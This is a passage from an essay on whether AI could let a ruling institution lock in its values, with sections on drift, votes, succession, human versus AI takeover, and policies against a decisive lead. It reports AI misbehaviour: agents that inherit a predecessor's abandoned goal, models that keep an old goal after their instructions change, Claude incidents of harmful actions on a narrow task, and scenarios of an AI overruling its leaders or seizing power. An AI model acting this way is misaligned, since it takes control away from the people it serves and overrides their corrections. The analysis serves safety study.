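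One experiment suggests that developers could prevent harmful fine-tuning from making a model broadly misaligned. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) found a small set of directions linked to this misalignment in the internal activity of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a fairly small open model. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning cut the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7 per cent to zero. Adding them to a model that had never had the harmful training raised the rate to as much as 45.4 per cent.

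This suggests that a model can learn something new while part of its character stays the same, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to keep an AI's values fixed. But the protection had to be in place during training, because editing the model's weights afterwards did not remove the bad disposition. An institution would therefore have to know in advance which part of its AI to protect, and it might not know this for kinds of drift it had never seen.

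Models can also acquire values without anyone intending it. *Value Drifts* (2025) tracked small open models through their later training and found that they acquired their values very early in fine-tuning, even from ordinary instruction datasets meant to make them helpful. Different datasets produced different values, and training on people's preferences afterwards changed those values little. This stability could give some reassurance to a founder who wants to keep a system's values fixed, but the founder would first have to check which values the instructions had taught.

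Preventing an AI from changing may also limit its ability to learn. In *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift*, Si and Qin (2026) studied small neural networks that learned a series of tasks. They found that some ways of protecting old knowledge kept the networks' internal representations more stable, but that suppressing changes in these representations could limit later learning. The networks classified images and did simple cognitive tasks, so the result bears only indirectly on values. If it carried over, an institution that made its AI very stable would also make it worse at handling new situations.

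### How well resets and votes might work

Earlier parts of a conversation can change a model's behaviour even when its weights stay the same. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 leading models from 10 organisations in long coding sessions and found substantial drift in some of them, mostly in their tone and how they described themselves. Replacing the history with a summary did not reliably undo the drift, but a single reminder of the intended role largely did. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes more serious cases, in which models drifted into reinforcing users' delusions or encouraging suicidal thoughts. Limiting certain internal activity while the model ran reduced the harmful behaviour.

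Accumulated experience can have a similar effect. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) reports that AI agents with a memory of past tasks sometimes behaved unsafely in tests where the same models without a memory never did. The change could come abruptly after a particular incident. This supports frequent resets, but it also means an annual inspection could easily miss the moment when an agent's behaviour changed.

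A reset system still has to find out what has been happening, and the records it reads may mislead it. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) had AI agents run a simulated stock portfolio for maximum profit while messages urged them to favour the environment. The newer models almost never departed from the profit goal over 30 rounds. But when they took over from GPT-4o-mini, an older model that had gradually abandoned the goal, many followed its example, and some seemed to recognise the correct goal but did not fully return to it. Only GPT-5.1 consistently kept to the goal across the stock-trading tests. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may do better, but the problem applies to any fresh copy briefed by a system that has already drifted.

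The institution would also have to preserve the software around the model. *Agent-ValueBench* (2026) argues that an agent's values can differ from those of the model inside it, because the agent's instructions, tools and memory also shape what it does. An exact copy of the founders' model might therefore act differently in a new government computer system.

Finnveden and colleagues propose majority votes to remove random drift. Votes work well if the voters' mistakes are independent, as the calculation for stored copies showed. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives a formula for what happens if they are not. Let N be the number of voters, p the chance that each is right, and ρ the average correlation between them. The variance of the share of correct votes is

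p(1 − p)(1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N.

As N grows, this approaches p(1 − p)ρ rather than zero. With a correlation of only 0.1, the average of a thousand votes has about the same variance as the average of ten independent votes.

The errors of today's language models are correlated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the correlation was substantially higher among more accurate models and among those with the same developer or basic design. In tests for *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. A vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. Models can make the same errors without communicating. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) describes the same kind of agreement in stock-market predictions from models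 that the researchers had questioned separately.

Using more varied models reduces errors slightly. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared diverse groups of models with equally capable ordinary groups on ten benchmarks. The diverse groups gave fewer wrong answers on all ten, but by at most 4.3 per 100 questions.

These are mostly errors of knowledge, and errors about values might follow a different pattern. But copies of one system would be even more alike than the models in these studies. An institution could add AI from other developers to catch mistakes the copies share. Those systems might also have different values, though, and then a vote could cause the drift it was meant to prevent.

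### What a million years demands

Even an institution with perfectly loyal AI has to survive to keep its values fixed. Like any earlier regime, it would need a yearly risk of collapse or overthrow below about one in 1.4 million to have an even chance of lasting a million years. For a trillion years, the limit is about one in 1.4 trillion. These limits apply to the combined risk from all causes, including rebels, hackers and asteroids.

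A society as fragile as the present one probably would not survive a million years of natural disasters. Finnveden and colleagues cite Ord's estimate that such disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance per century of causing human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation. This is roughly one in a million per year, which gives a 37 per cent chance of surviving for a million years.

A civilisation of machines would be much harder to destroy than a human one. Large asteroids and volcanic eruptions threaten people all over the world mainly because dust blocks sunlight and crops fail. Machines could run on nuclear power until the dust settled. They would not catch human diseases, and better technology could probably deflect most asteroids. The leaders of a human-machine singleton would still need food and medicine, but a few thousand people in well-stocked shelters are easier to protect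 than eight billion.

Rebels are harder to rule out than asteroids because they look for weaknesses. Finnveden and colleagues consider the extreme defence of assigning a loyal AI to watch each person all the time. In 2022, it cost about $10 an hour to rent eight computer chips that together probably matched or exceeded a human brain's processing power. At that price, watching eight billion people for a year would have cost about $700 trillion, around six times the world's annual output. But the price of computing has historically fallen by a factor of between six and 300 per decade. After one such decade, the cost would be between $2.3 trillion and $117 trillion, and a singleton might be far richer than today's world.

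Finnveden and colleagues think that a dominant institution could concentrate on stopping people from acquiring powerful weapons or leaving for parts of space it did not control. It might also have to suppress certain ideas, if hearing them could change its AI's values. Rival AI would need closer attention, because a less intelligent overseer may not understand what it is doing. The institution would have to keep its own AI at the frontier or forbid others from building better AI, so halting technological progress would work only if everyone else halted too.

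Finnveden and colleagues worry most about computer security in this part of their argument. A single attack might disable a centralised system everywhere, whereas in a divided world it would hurt only some countries. The copies that protect an institution against fires and earthquakes would increase this risk if they all ran the same software with the same weakness. The distant threat from aliens would mostly disappear after about 150 billion years, when the expansion of space would have put all but a few dozen galaxies out of reach.

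No institution could confirm from experience that it was safe enough. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its yearly risk of failure was below 7 in 10 million, an institution would need to run for more than four million years without failing. Its founders would have to rely on theory and simulations, which could leave out a danger nobody had thought of.

They would not have to achieve such a low risk immediately, though. MacAskill describes in *Persistent Path-Dependence* how leaders who secured their power for ten years could use that time to secure it for another 20, then another 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Their chance of success depends on how fast the risk falls. If each period carried a 10 per cent risk of failure, the regime would have about a 17 per cent chance of surviving the 17 periods needed to last a million years. If the risk halved each period,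 from 10 per cent to 5 and then 2.5, its chance of lasting indefinitely would be about 81 per cent.

Finnveden and colleagues are most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, because an institution could achieve it by giving up growth and new technology. They consider the arguments about storage and disruption solid, but are somewhat less certain of the one about AI carrying out the founders' intentions, since they cannot identify and exclude every possible source of drift. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years, and that the arguments fairly robustly support a probability of at least 20 per cent. The lower figure seems more defensible, given how little anyone knows about preventing drift in systems that keep learning.

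### Surveillance, commitments and the shaping of preferences

Other technologies could help people hold on to power in the meantime. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) discuss several that could arrive together if AI compressed a century of technological progress into a decade. AI could search vast amounts of data for signs of dissent, and accurate lie detectors could test the loyalty of officials. The same tools could expose people planning a coup or a biological attack.

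Lie detection would be hard to use on a whole population. Suppose a detector catches 99 per cent of plotters and wrongly accuses 1 per cent of innocent people. If there were 1,000 plotters among eight billion people, it would catch 990 of them and accuse about 80 million innocent people. Human police could not investigate everyone accused, though a government with billions of AI workers could. Testing only the few hundred senior officials best placed to organise a coup would be far more practical.

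MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a machine-enforced pact between two powers could continue even if both came to regret it. Rival factions within a singleton could use the same method to lock in a compromise on values. But each side would have to be able to inspect the machines and understand what it found, because machines secretly loyal to one side would be worse than no enforcer.

People might also change what they or others want. Advances in neuroscience could let a religious believer remove his ability to doubt, or do the same to his children. In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill suggests that future dictators might not need much surveillance, because they could create AI, and perhaps people, that sincerely supported them. Such methods are still speculative for humans. They would also give great power to whoever designed the next generation, so a small change in the designers'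 values could spread to everyone after them.

### When living people stay at the top

Much of the argument that a system could keep its values fixed would apply to an institution without people. But a human-machine singleton is led by people, who age, quarrel and change their minds. Whether its values stay fixed depends on whether its AI obeys the leaders' current wishes or the stored values.

If the AI obeys whoever currently leads, storing the original values perfectly hardly matters. Suppose a new generation of leaders takes over every 30 years, and each has a 1 per cent chance of abandoning a central value. That value has an even chance of lasting about 2,000 years, which is as long as some religions have lasted. For an even chance of lasting a million years, the risk per generation would have to be about one in 48,000. No method of choosing or educating successors has come close to being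 that reliable.

If the AI obeys the stored values, it may have to overrule the people it serves. Suppose a ruler stores a copy of his mind at 40 and decides at 70 to free a conquered country. A fresh copy of his younger self hears a fair summary of the plan and objects, so the older man has drifted according to the methods for detecting drift. If the AI follows him anyway, his values are not fixed. If it blocks him, he no longer rules, and the singleton would keep pursuing aims that a person once chose without any living person directing it.

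The AI might also fail to follow its leaders' change of mind for less principled reasons. In one test, Menon and colleagues replaced the goal in an agent's instructions halfway through a task. Two of the models, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, consistently carried on with the old goal. The version of Claude that reasoned before acting was much better at switching. Leaders who wanted to be able to revise their aims would have to check that their AI had adopted the new ones.

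If two leaders disagreed about what the founders had wanted, whoever managed the stored minds would gain power. That person would choose which copies to consult and what to tell them, so a dishonest official could influence the verdict without altering any data. The leaders could give this job to AI, but they might then disagree about which AI to trust.

Longer lives would solve the problem of succession but not the others. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Such a government would have no generational change, but each copy would know that the others, like Stalin, did not tolerate rivals. Finnveden and colleagues also point out that copies of a human brain could come into conflict because each would care about its own happiness.

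A ruler who altered his own brain to make his convictions permanent would avoid some of these difficulties, since he could stay in charge without putting those convictions at risk. But he could fix only the opinions he already had. He would still have to decide questions he had never considered, and two copies of him that had lived apart for a century might decide them differently.

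## Whether a singleton's leaders would lock in values, and whether that would be bad

Leaders who could fix their values for a million years might not want to. Most have more urgent concerns, and many would dislike a decision they could never take back. The fourth step of the argument therefore holds only if leaders have a motive for lock-in, or if values can become fixed without anyone deciding that they should.

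### Why leaders might want stability

Finnveden and colleagues say fairly little about motives in *AGI and Lock-in*, because their main claim is about feasibility. The simplest motive they mention is attachment to an ideal. Anyone with a view about how the future should go has some reason to stop it from straying too far, whether their ideals are gentle or brutal. A libertarian government might want permanent limits on interference with people's freedom. Almost any government would want to prevent the use of weapons that could destroy civilisation, and that ban would have to be permanent because even one use could be catastrophic.

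Leaders might also want stability for their own safety. Wars and shifts of power come largely from technological and social change, and AI that thinks much faster than people could speed up both. If a government had a 2 per cent chance of falling each year at today's pace, and events then moved 30 times as fast, its yearly chance of falling would rise to 45 per cent. A leader who wanted a 95 per cent chance of staying in power for 40 years would have to reduce that to about 0.13 per cent. The government would then have an even chance of lasting 540 years, although its leader had only wanted to stay safe for the rest of their life.

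Much of the effort would come at the beginning, for instance in reorganising the government so that it could continuously check its most important AI systems. Extra stability might then take few further resources. Using those resources would also seem a smaller sacrifice to a very rich society, because people who already have nearly everything they want give up little by spending more on security. Leaders who wanted as much as possible of something, in every galaxy and for all time, would have an even stronger reason to invest in stability, since if they later lost control they would lose almost everything they cared about.

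A singleton's leaders could lock in their values gradually rather than in a single decision. Finnveden and colleagues describe a group that first makes society stable in other ways, then reflects on its values for hundreds of years, becoming steadily more confident and less likely to change its mind. For example, a ruling council might review its charter every 50 years and find each time that fewer members wanted to amend it. After ten reviews, the charter could be almost as fixed as if the council had voted to make it permanent.

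Values might settle even if nobody tried to stabilise them. This could happen if people stopped ageing, all the important technologies already existed, and anyone could easily align AI with any goal. It would also help if AI were equally good at gaining wealth and power whatever its final goal, because then no set of values would have a competitive advantage.

### A small chance every year

Finnveden and colleagues also argue that even a small chance of lock-in adds up. If society has a fixed chance p of entering a stable state each year, the chance that it has done so within n years is

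1 − (1 − p)ⁿ,

which gets as close to 100 per cent as one likes if n is large enough. However, the conclusion depends on p staying the same. The table compares three cases that all start with a yearly chance of one in 10,000.

| Yearly chance of entering a stable state | Within 10,000 years | Within a million years | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 63% | Almost 100% | 100% |
| Falls to a half after 1,000 years, a third after 2,000, a quarter after 3,000 and so on | 21% | 50% | 100% |
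| Halves every 1,000 years | 13% | 13% | 13% |

Lock-in may never happen if its probability declines fast, though a slow decline would only delay it. Finnveden and colleagues partly answer this by arguing that if many stable states are fairly likely today and all of them later become permanently unlikely, something must be keeping society out of them, so some stabilisation has already happened. A constitution that reliably stopped anyone from seizing permanent control would be an example. This is a good reply, but it makes the conclusion much weaker, because locking in one protection is very different from locking in a ruler's values.

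The argument also assumes that society never leaves a stable state. If society has a yearly chance p of entering such a state and a yearly chance q of leaving it, then in the long run it spends p/(p + q) of its time there. If p is one in 10,000, that share is 99 per cent when q is one in a million, but only 9 per cent when q is one in 1,000.

Even if lock-in is nearly certain eventually, it may come much too late to preserve the values of the people who first gain control. In *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?*, Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, says it is unclear whether an advanced civilisation would ever preserve its goals, and that its values might drift a long way before it did. A singleton might last for 50,000 years and then lock in values that its founders would have hated. The yearly-chance argument therefore supports the claim that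 some features of society will eventually be locked in, but it gives little reason to think that a particular group's values will be.

### Why leaders might leave things open

Finnveden and colleagues accept that almost nobody might want to build an institution whose goal its own founders could no longer change. People know they have changed their minds before. In 1789, Thomas Jefferson suggested in a letter to James Madison that every constitution should expire after 19 years, because one generation had no right to bind the next. Madison replied that a government that kept expiring would lose people's respect, and that later generations benefited from much of what earlier ones had done.

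But a leader can bind everyone else without binding himself. An absolute ruler might order the AI to obey him for as long as he lives and to follow his last recorded wishes afterwards. He could change his mind at any time before his death, when the lock-in would happen. This would appeal to leaders who trust their future selves more than their successors, and it seems a more likely route to lock-in than a founder deliberately binding himself.

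Most people might reach similar views about what is good if they thought for long enough, and it would then matter less who was in charge. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, MacAskill and Moorhouse distinguish several conditions for this hope to be met: most people with power would have to reach the same view, the view would have to be correct, and they would have to care enough to act on it. The last condition is separate because a dictator could conclude that cruelty is wrong and continue to be cruel.

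The rulers would also have to think about their values, and absolute power gives them little reason to. Nobody could make them listen to criticism, and their AI might tell them whatever they wanted to hear. Overall, rulers seem quite likely to want lasting security for themselves and a few principles, but less likely to want to fix a complete set of values. The danger is that the systems they build for security would also work for locking in a complete set of values.

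### What a singleton could fix, and what it could ruin

Locking in bad values would be bad, but people also disagree about whether there should be a singleton at all. Bostrom thinks the main benefit of a singleton would be its ability to solve global coordination problems. It could end arms races, which are expensive even if they never lead to war, and prevent a race to settle space. A model by Robin Hanson predicts that competitors in such a race might use up much of what they were trying to claim. If people created a singleton by agreement before anyone had a decisive advantage, it might also share the benefits of new technology more fairly than whoever would otherwise have won.

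The main danger is that "if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilization goes bad". Invasions and the example of other countries helped end past regimes, but a singleton would face neither. It would also have no competitors to overtake it, and its people would have nowhere else to go.

A rough calculation suggests that the lack of outside help may matter more than the lack of variety. Suppose that each year a well-governed country has a 1 per cent chance of becoming terribly governed, and a terribly governed country has a 4 per cent chance of recovering. In the long run, each country is terribly governed 20 per cent of the time. A singleton with the same 1 per cent chance of becoming terribly governed but, without outside help, only a 0.1 per cent chance of recovering would be terribly governed 91 per cent of the time. To bring that down to 20 per cent, it would have to be 40 times less likely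 than an ordinary country to become terribly governed in any given year.

A good singleton could lower the danger by keeping many different societies inside it, as Bostrom suggests. People could then compare them and move between them. But the singleton would have to tolerate societies that made its own government look bad, and it could end them at any time.

### Values that competition wears away

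A world without a singleton could also lose what people value. A race for advanced AI can make developers neglect safety. In *AI Governance*, the political scientist Allan Dafoe (2020), now at Google DeepMind, extends this point to any human value that gets in the way of competitive performance, and calls the loss of such values "value erosion". He suggests that global economic competition may already be eroding privacy, relative equality and markets free of monopolies. He thinks competition could, in the long run, lead to the spread of countries, companies or AI systems that lock in bad values.

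Even a small disadvantage in economic growth can force a society to change its way of life if the disadvantage lasts. Suppose two societies start with equal economies. One grows by 4 per cent a year, and the other grows by 3 per cent because it gives its people more leisure. After about 240 years, the first economy is ten times as large as the second. If the richer society wants the leisured society's land, the leisured society may have to copy it or submit. Dafoe made a similar point in a later interview with 80,000 Hours, saying that a technology opens a door and "it's military economic competition that forces us through".

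This could happen without anyone intending it, which makes it hard to stop. David Duvenaud, one of the researchers behind the idea of gradual disempowerment, told 80,000 Hours that civilisation could head towards outcomes nobody wants, such as "growth for growth's sake", even if every AI faithfully served its owner.

But competition can also protect what people value. Parents pay more for safe car seats, so manufacturers compete to make them safer. Competition is most dangerous when the people it harms are not the ones choosing, as when an army that spares civilians loses to one that doesn't.

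Value erosion also has possible remedies other than a singleton. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, gives the rise of agriculture as an example of an enormous change that nobody chose but competitive pressure caused. He thinks a world government could in principle stop such pressure, but so could strong cooperation between states, or a strong military advantage for defenders. A country that nobody can conquer can survive even if it is inefficient. Without any of these three, he finds it difficult to see what would stop competition from determining the future. Anyone who accepts a singleton because of value erosion should therefore first explain why the other two would fail.

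### Hanson's objection to controlling change

Robin Hanson worries more about attempts to stop values from changing than about the change itself. In *Regulating Infinity*, a 2014 blog post, he predicted that people would increasingly want governments to prevent such change. If people live longer and society changes faster, the old will share the world with more generations whose values they dislike. Some people around 1900 thought that large-scale organisation had made vast government control both efficient and necessary, and totalitarian states followed. Hanson compared these people with the futurists who wanted a superintelligent computer to take over and protect human values.

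Hanson returned to the subject in *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, after ChatGPT had made many people nervous. Cultures have changed greatly over the last 100,000 years, roughly as fast as technology and the economy. If economic and technological change speeds up more than 50-fold in the next century or so, as he expects, our descendants will soon have very different values even if they are all human. He thinks most people would have voted against most past changes if they had seen them coming. A world that could vote on such changes might stop this one, then the next, "until progress grinds to a halt".

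History somewhat supports this argument. If medieval Europeans had been able to lock in their values, they would probably have made their religion compulsory forever and kept women subordinate to men. They would have believed, as people do now, that they were protecting what mattered most.

MacAskill wants to keep values open to change by limiting competition between nations, and has suggested international rules to stop any one country from becoming too populous. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson replies that a central power strong enough to enforce such rules could itself lock in values, and would probably do so much faster than competition would.

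A weakness in Hanson's argument is that if future values will become as foreign to us as he expects, people who care about the future have more reason to want control over it. He can answer that change has turned out well so far, but in his Quillette article *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023) he concedes that "maybe we just got lucky" and says that creating central powers to control change worldwide "may be a proposal worth considering". The disagreement is partly about how likely drift is to end badly. Someone who expects drift to be mostly harmless should fear a world government more, while someone who expects it to end in a world without happiness or even consciousness might accept considerable oppression to prevent it.

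### A human ruler compared with an AI one

Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), a rough research note by Tom Davidson, questions the common view that human control of the future would obviously be better than AI control. The note is about a person or small group that uses AI to seize the world.

Davidson first compares the average person with the average AI. Evolution often rewarded people for being selfish when they could get away with it. Developers try to reward AI for being helpful and honest, and can watch it far more closely than any society watches its members. He therefore expects AI to live up to human moral standards better than most people do.

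But the comparison could reverse among those that would seize power, because Davidson is much less certain about AI's values than about people's. Suppose that scores for people's values follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, while AI systems' scores follow one with an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 2. If any person or AI scoring below −1 would seize power given the chance, about 16 per cent of each group would do so. Those people would score −1.5 on average, and those AI systems −2.1. The AI systems that would take over therefore have worse values on average than the people who would, even though the average AI has better values than the average person.

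Davidson thinks this picture is misleading, because whether someone seizes power depends mostly on how much they respect laws and other people's freedom, and only partly on what they want in the long run. An AI might take over because its developers had failed to make it accept human control, even though they had given it fairly good aims. A human usurper would probably be unusually self-obsessed and manipulative, and might be vengeful or sadistic. Davidson leans towards thinking that AI takeover would be less bad than human takeover.

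LessWrong commenters disagreed about several steps of the argument in *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*. One accepted the argument if alignment is easy, but expected AI to have much worse values if developers relied heavily on rewarding it for results. Another pointed out that neural networks often learn goals their trainers never intended. For example, a network meant to recognise tumours learned to recognise the rulers in the pictures.

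The same critic argued that almost no competent person wants humanity to go extinct, whereas an AI with unintended goals could easily cause extinction. The critic added that as long as people survive, even under a tyrant, things might improve later. Someone else replied that no human has ever had absolute power, so there is little evidence of how one would use it. In this view, a ruler who no longer needed other people might replace most of them with AI companions he liked better.

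The reply about extinction is strong, but less so when the ruler locks in his values, because lock-in removes much of the chance of later improvement. It still counts in favour of a human ruler who can change his mind. Davidson's confidence in the character of AI also looks less justified than it did in January 2025. Even then, he worried that training on automated tasks would reward efficiency more than kindness, and Anthropic's 2026 incidents, in which Claude models took harmful actions while pursuing a narrow task, fit that worry.

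Part of the disagreement would remain even if everyone agreed about how AI would behave. In a *Better Futures* discussion thread, Fin Moorhouse describes a "humanity forever" view, on which a future run by AI might seem empty even if the AI did nothing morally offensive. Others hope for a "worthy successor" that is radically different from humanity. An essay from Forethought defends handing the future to AI that pursues the good, and suggests that current human values could govern nearby space while AI made the best use of the rest.

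### How far a pleasant future could fall short

MacAskill's essay series *Better Futures* claims that even futures much pleasanter than the tyrannies and unwanted worlds discussed so far could waste most of what was possible. *Introducing Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) separates "surviving", which means avoiding catastrophes that leave almost nothing of value, from "flourishing", which is how good the future is if we survive. He thinks there is more to gain from improving flourishing than from improving our chance of survival. In one illustration, humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving, and its future would then be 10 per cent as good as it could be, so the expected value is 8 per cent of the maximum. Removing all risk of catastrophe would raise that to 10 per cent, while making the surviving futures as good as possible would raise it to 80 per cent.

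The 10 per cent figure needs defending, since most people would expect a rich and peaceful future to be quite close to the best possible one. Moorhouse and MacAskill try to defend something like it in Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025). They imagine a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people are wonderfully happy, free to live almost as they like and no longer at war, and then look for ways this world could still be a moral disaster.

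One example is the treatment of digital minds. If people can own conscious software and do what they like with it, most beings might live much worse lives than they could have. But if digital minds get the vote and quickly outnumber everyone else, they will control society, which would also be a disaster if human values are especially important. Another example is the settlement of space, where whoever arrives first might take almost everything, but dividing it equally might leave enormous resources with people who have no good use for them.

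Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest treating the value of the future as a product of many such factors. If there are ten, and society scores 80 per cent on each, the future achieves only 11 per cent of its maximum value. A zero on any factor would reduce the total to zero. In support, they observe that most past societies accepted serious wrongs, such as slavery, without most of their members recognising them as wrong. The present is also seriously wrong according to many moral views, though for different reasons.

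The claim depends heavily on how one measures value. Forethought defines one future as more than twice as good as another if a 50–50 gamble between the better future and extinction would be preferable to the worse future for certain. If the common-sense utopia is less than half as good as the best future, we should therefore give it up for a coin toss between the best future and extinction. Most people would surely refuse. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that their view isn't intuitively obvious, but they find it hard to construct a plausible moral theory that avoids it. A reader could reasonably take the refusal as evidence against the theories that imply their view.

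A target can be small and still likely to be hit. *Convergence and Compromise* makes a comparison with flight. Very few arrangements of metal can fly, but aircraft are common because engineers aimed to build them. People with different values could also trade, so that each got most of what they cared about. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* presents such trade as a reason for some hope, but lists intense concentration of power among the things that could prevent it, along with threats and majorities that ban whatever is most valuable.

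So the argument matters for singletons run by decent people. Kind leaders who locked in the common-sense utopia would end war and poverty, but they might also make permanent a mistake they could not see. MacAskill made this point in an interview with Wiblin recorded in February 2026. Readers can agree with him without accepting the 10 per cent figure, because even a society that has got most things right loses something if it can never correct the rest.

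### How many people should rule

If good outcomes are hard to find, it helps to have more people looking for them. In its work on moral diversity, Forethought used several simple models of this idea to estimate that the best number of rulers is between 10,000 and a million.

In one model, most people care little about distant galaxies. A few would use them for whatever is really best, and a few others would use them for something incompatible. If there are B people in the first group and R in the second, and they split the galaxies equally, the future achieves B/(B + R) of its potential. A third group, the destroyers, would ruin everything if even one of them had power. Suppose that one person in 10,000 belongs to the first group, one in 10,000 to the second, and one in a million to the third. If the rulers are a random sample of humanity, the expected results are:

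| Number of rulers | Expected share of the best future |
|---|---|
| 25 | 0.2% |
| 1,000 | 9% |
| 10,000 | 43% |
| 100,000 | 45% |
| 1,000,000 | 18% |
| 8 billion | 0% |

A very small group does badly because it probably contains nobody who wants to do what is best. Very large groups do badly only because of the destroyers. Without them, the figure stays at about 50 per cent however many people share power. The destroyers are the least convincing part of the model, because any one of them can ruin the universe and the others have no way to stop it, although they would see the danger and could demand safeguards.

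Another model concerns projects that everyone values a little. Suppose each ruler values a unit of resources spent on a shared project a thousandth as much as a unit spent on their own favourite cause. If 1,000 rulers each contribute one unit, each gains as much as they gave up, and with more than 1,000 they all come out ahead. A group of 25 would never fund the project, because each member would lose by contributing.

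A group of rulers could also improve one another's thinking through argument, while a lone dictator may have only flatterers and dependants to argue with. Most of this benefit would come from moving from one ruler to a few dozen or a few hundred, or from one like-minded faction to several with different ideologies.

Forethought thinks the ideal number is probably higher than these models suggest. The models are crude, but they make it hard to defend rule by a handful of people on the grounds that those people might be wise.

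### Locking in protections instead of answers

Anyone who fears both lock-in and drift may want to make a few things permanent and leave the rest open. Finnveden and colleagues think it plausible that some basic human rights should last forever, and that an institution should otherwise change only through approved means, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. People may even have to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. MacAskill calls this the "lock-in paradox".

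A permanent official religion and a permanent right to criticise all religions would both lock something in, but only the right to criticise would let people discover that they had been wrong. Someone who expects to be wrong about many things can therefore support that right without knowing which religion, if any, is true. The philosopher Joshua Stein describes a similar humility in *What We Owe to the Future, William MacAskill*, his review of MacAskill's book. He explains that future people will probably have better insight than we do, just as our insight differs from that of past generations.

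The long reflection is the most ambitious version of this idea. Ord and MacAskill imagine a period in which humanity, safe from catastrophe, debates what a good future would be before doing anything irreversible, such as settling other stars. It could last for centuries. MacAskill now treats it as one example of what he calls "viatopia", a state of society from which people could find their way to an excellent future without knowing in advance what it looks like. In an essay for Forethought, he compares viatopia to higher ground that lost travellers climb to see the terrain.

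Waiting is worthwhile only if the risk of someone seizing permanent control in the meantime is low enough. Suppose that acting now would achieve 30 per cent of the value of the best future, that 2,000 years of reflection would raise this to 60 per cent, and that a seizure during that time would destroy all value. Waiting is then better only if the chance of a seizure is below about 3.4 per cent per century. No world order has ever offered that much security for 2,000 years, so the long reflection would need some of the same stabilising technology as a lock-in.

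It would also need someone to keep the peace. Hanson's objection is strongest here, because a power able to prevent every war and every unauthorised spaceship for centuries would be very close to a singleton. He also doubts that careful deliberation has changed values much in the past. According to a comment on *Decoupling deliberation from competition*, modern standards of reasoning spread partly because societies that adopted them became richer and stronger. Without that competitive pressure, a society might slip back into worse ways of thinking and confidently reach wrong conclusions even after centuries of debate.

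Protections also contain judgements about values. Founders who write a charter giving rights to "every person" have to settle whether a digital mind is a person, and founders of a democracy have to decide who may vote before anyone can vote on it. If later generations can change these answers, a determined majority could use that power to take someone's rights away. If they can't, the founders' opinion about digital minds becomes as permanent as a dictator's values would be. The founders could require very large majorities to remove rights and smaller ones to extend them, which would make the mistakes that harm people the hardest to introduce. But this rule would not always be safe, because extending the vote to billions of new minds could let them repeal everything else.

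## What could prevent a singleton or keep it correctable

Some proposals to prevent a human-machine singleton would stop any developer from getting far ahead. Others would make it harder for a few people to take over the leading developer, or for one state to dominate the others. A few would keep a dominant institution open to change. Almost all would have to be in place before a singleton forms, because a singleton could by definition defeat any outsider who tried to enforce them.

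### Making companies sell what they use

The most direct way to prevent a decisive lead is to keep several developers at a similar level. Cotra, who fears that one company could overpower governments, suggests requiring companies to sell outsiders any model they use internally. Rivals could then use the leader's best AI in their own research. The public would also find out sooner what the strongest AI could do.

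In November 2026, Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public* proposed a similar rule that covers only research. Developers could use only publicly released models to improve their AI. Using a chart from METR's October assessment of Anthropic, Brinton estimated that the company's internal models were on average about five points ahead of its public ones on a capability index between late February and late September.

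The main objection is that some models are too dangerous to sell. The cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December came from tests of unreleased models. Under Cotra's rule, a company that wanted to keep using such a model would have to sell it to people who might find the same weaknesses and exploit them. A company could also follow the rule without giving up much of its advantage by, say, running a million copies itself and selling enough capacity for 10,000. Regulators would have to check prices, waiting times and whether customers got the same model as staff. Cotra accepts that a third party would need to verify compliance, and no government has adopted the rule.

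### Why a close race leaves less time for safety work

Keeping developers level also leaves each of them less time to make its AI safe, as Cotra recognises. Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, describes what careful companies could do if nobody manages to stop the race. They would pause together for as long as their joint lead over the nearest careless rival lasted, spend that time on alignment research, and release their AI just before the rival overtook them. A six-month lead would give them six months. ("SURA" stands for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", the policy Alexander is arguing against.)

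CA23 (2026) argues in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* that Anthropic's conduct suggests a plan to race to the most capable AI it can control, use up its lead on alignment, and then complete the intelligence explosion and gamble on a "pivotal act". This is one critic's reading, and Anthropic has not announced such a plan. In AI safety, a pivotal act usually means a single drastic step that stops everyone else from building dangerous AI, and a company that could take one would be close to having a decisive advantage. The plan depends on one developer being ahead of the others, which Cotra's rule is meant to prevent. CA23 also expects the lead to be less than a month, which would leave hardly any time for alignment work.

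A toy example shows the conflict. Suppose the leader in AI spends its whole lead on safety work. The risk of losing control of AI starts at 30 per cent and halves with every six months of this work, but each month of lead adds two percentage points to the risk that the leader seizes power.

| Situation | Risk of losing control | Risk of a seizure of power | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lead | 30% | 0% | 30% |
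| Three-month lead | 21% | 6% | 27% |
| Six-month lead | 15% | 12% | 27% |
| Twelve-month lead | 7.5% | 24% | 31.5% |
| No lead, but everyone slows down for 12 months | 7.5% | 0% | 7.5% |

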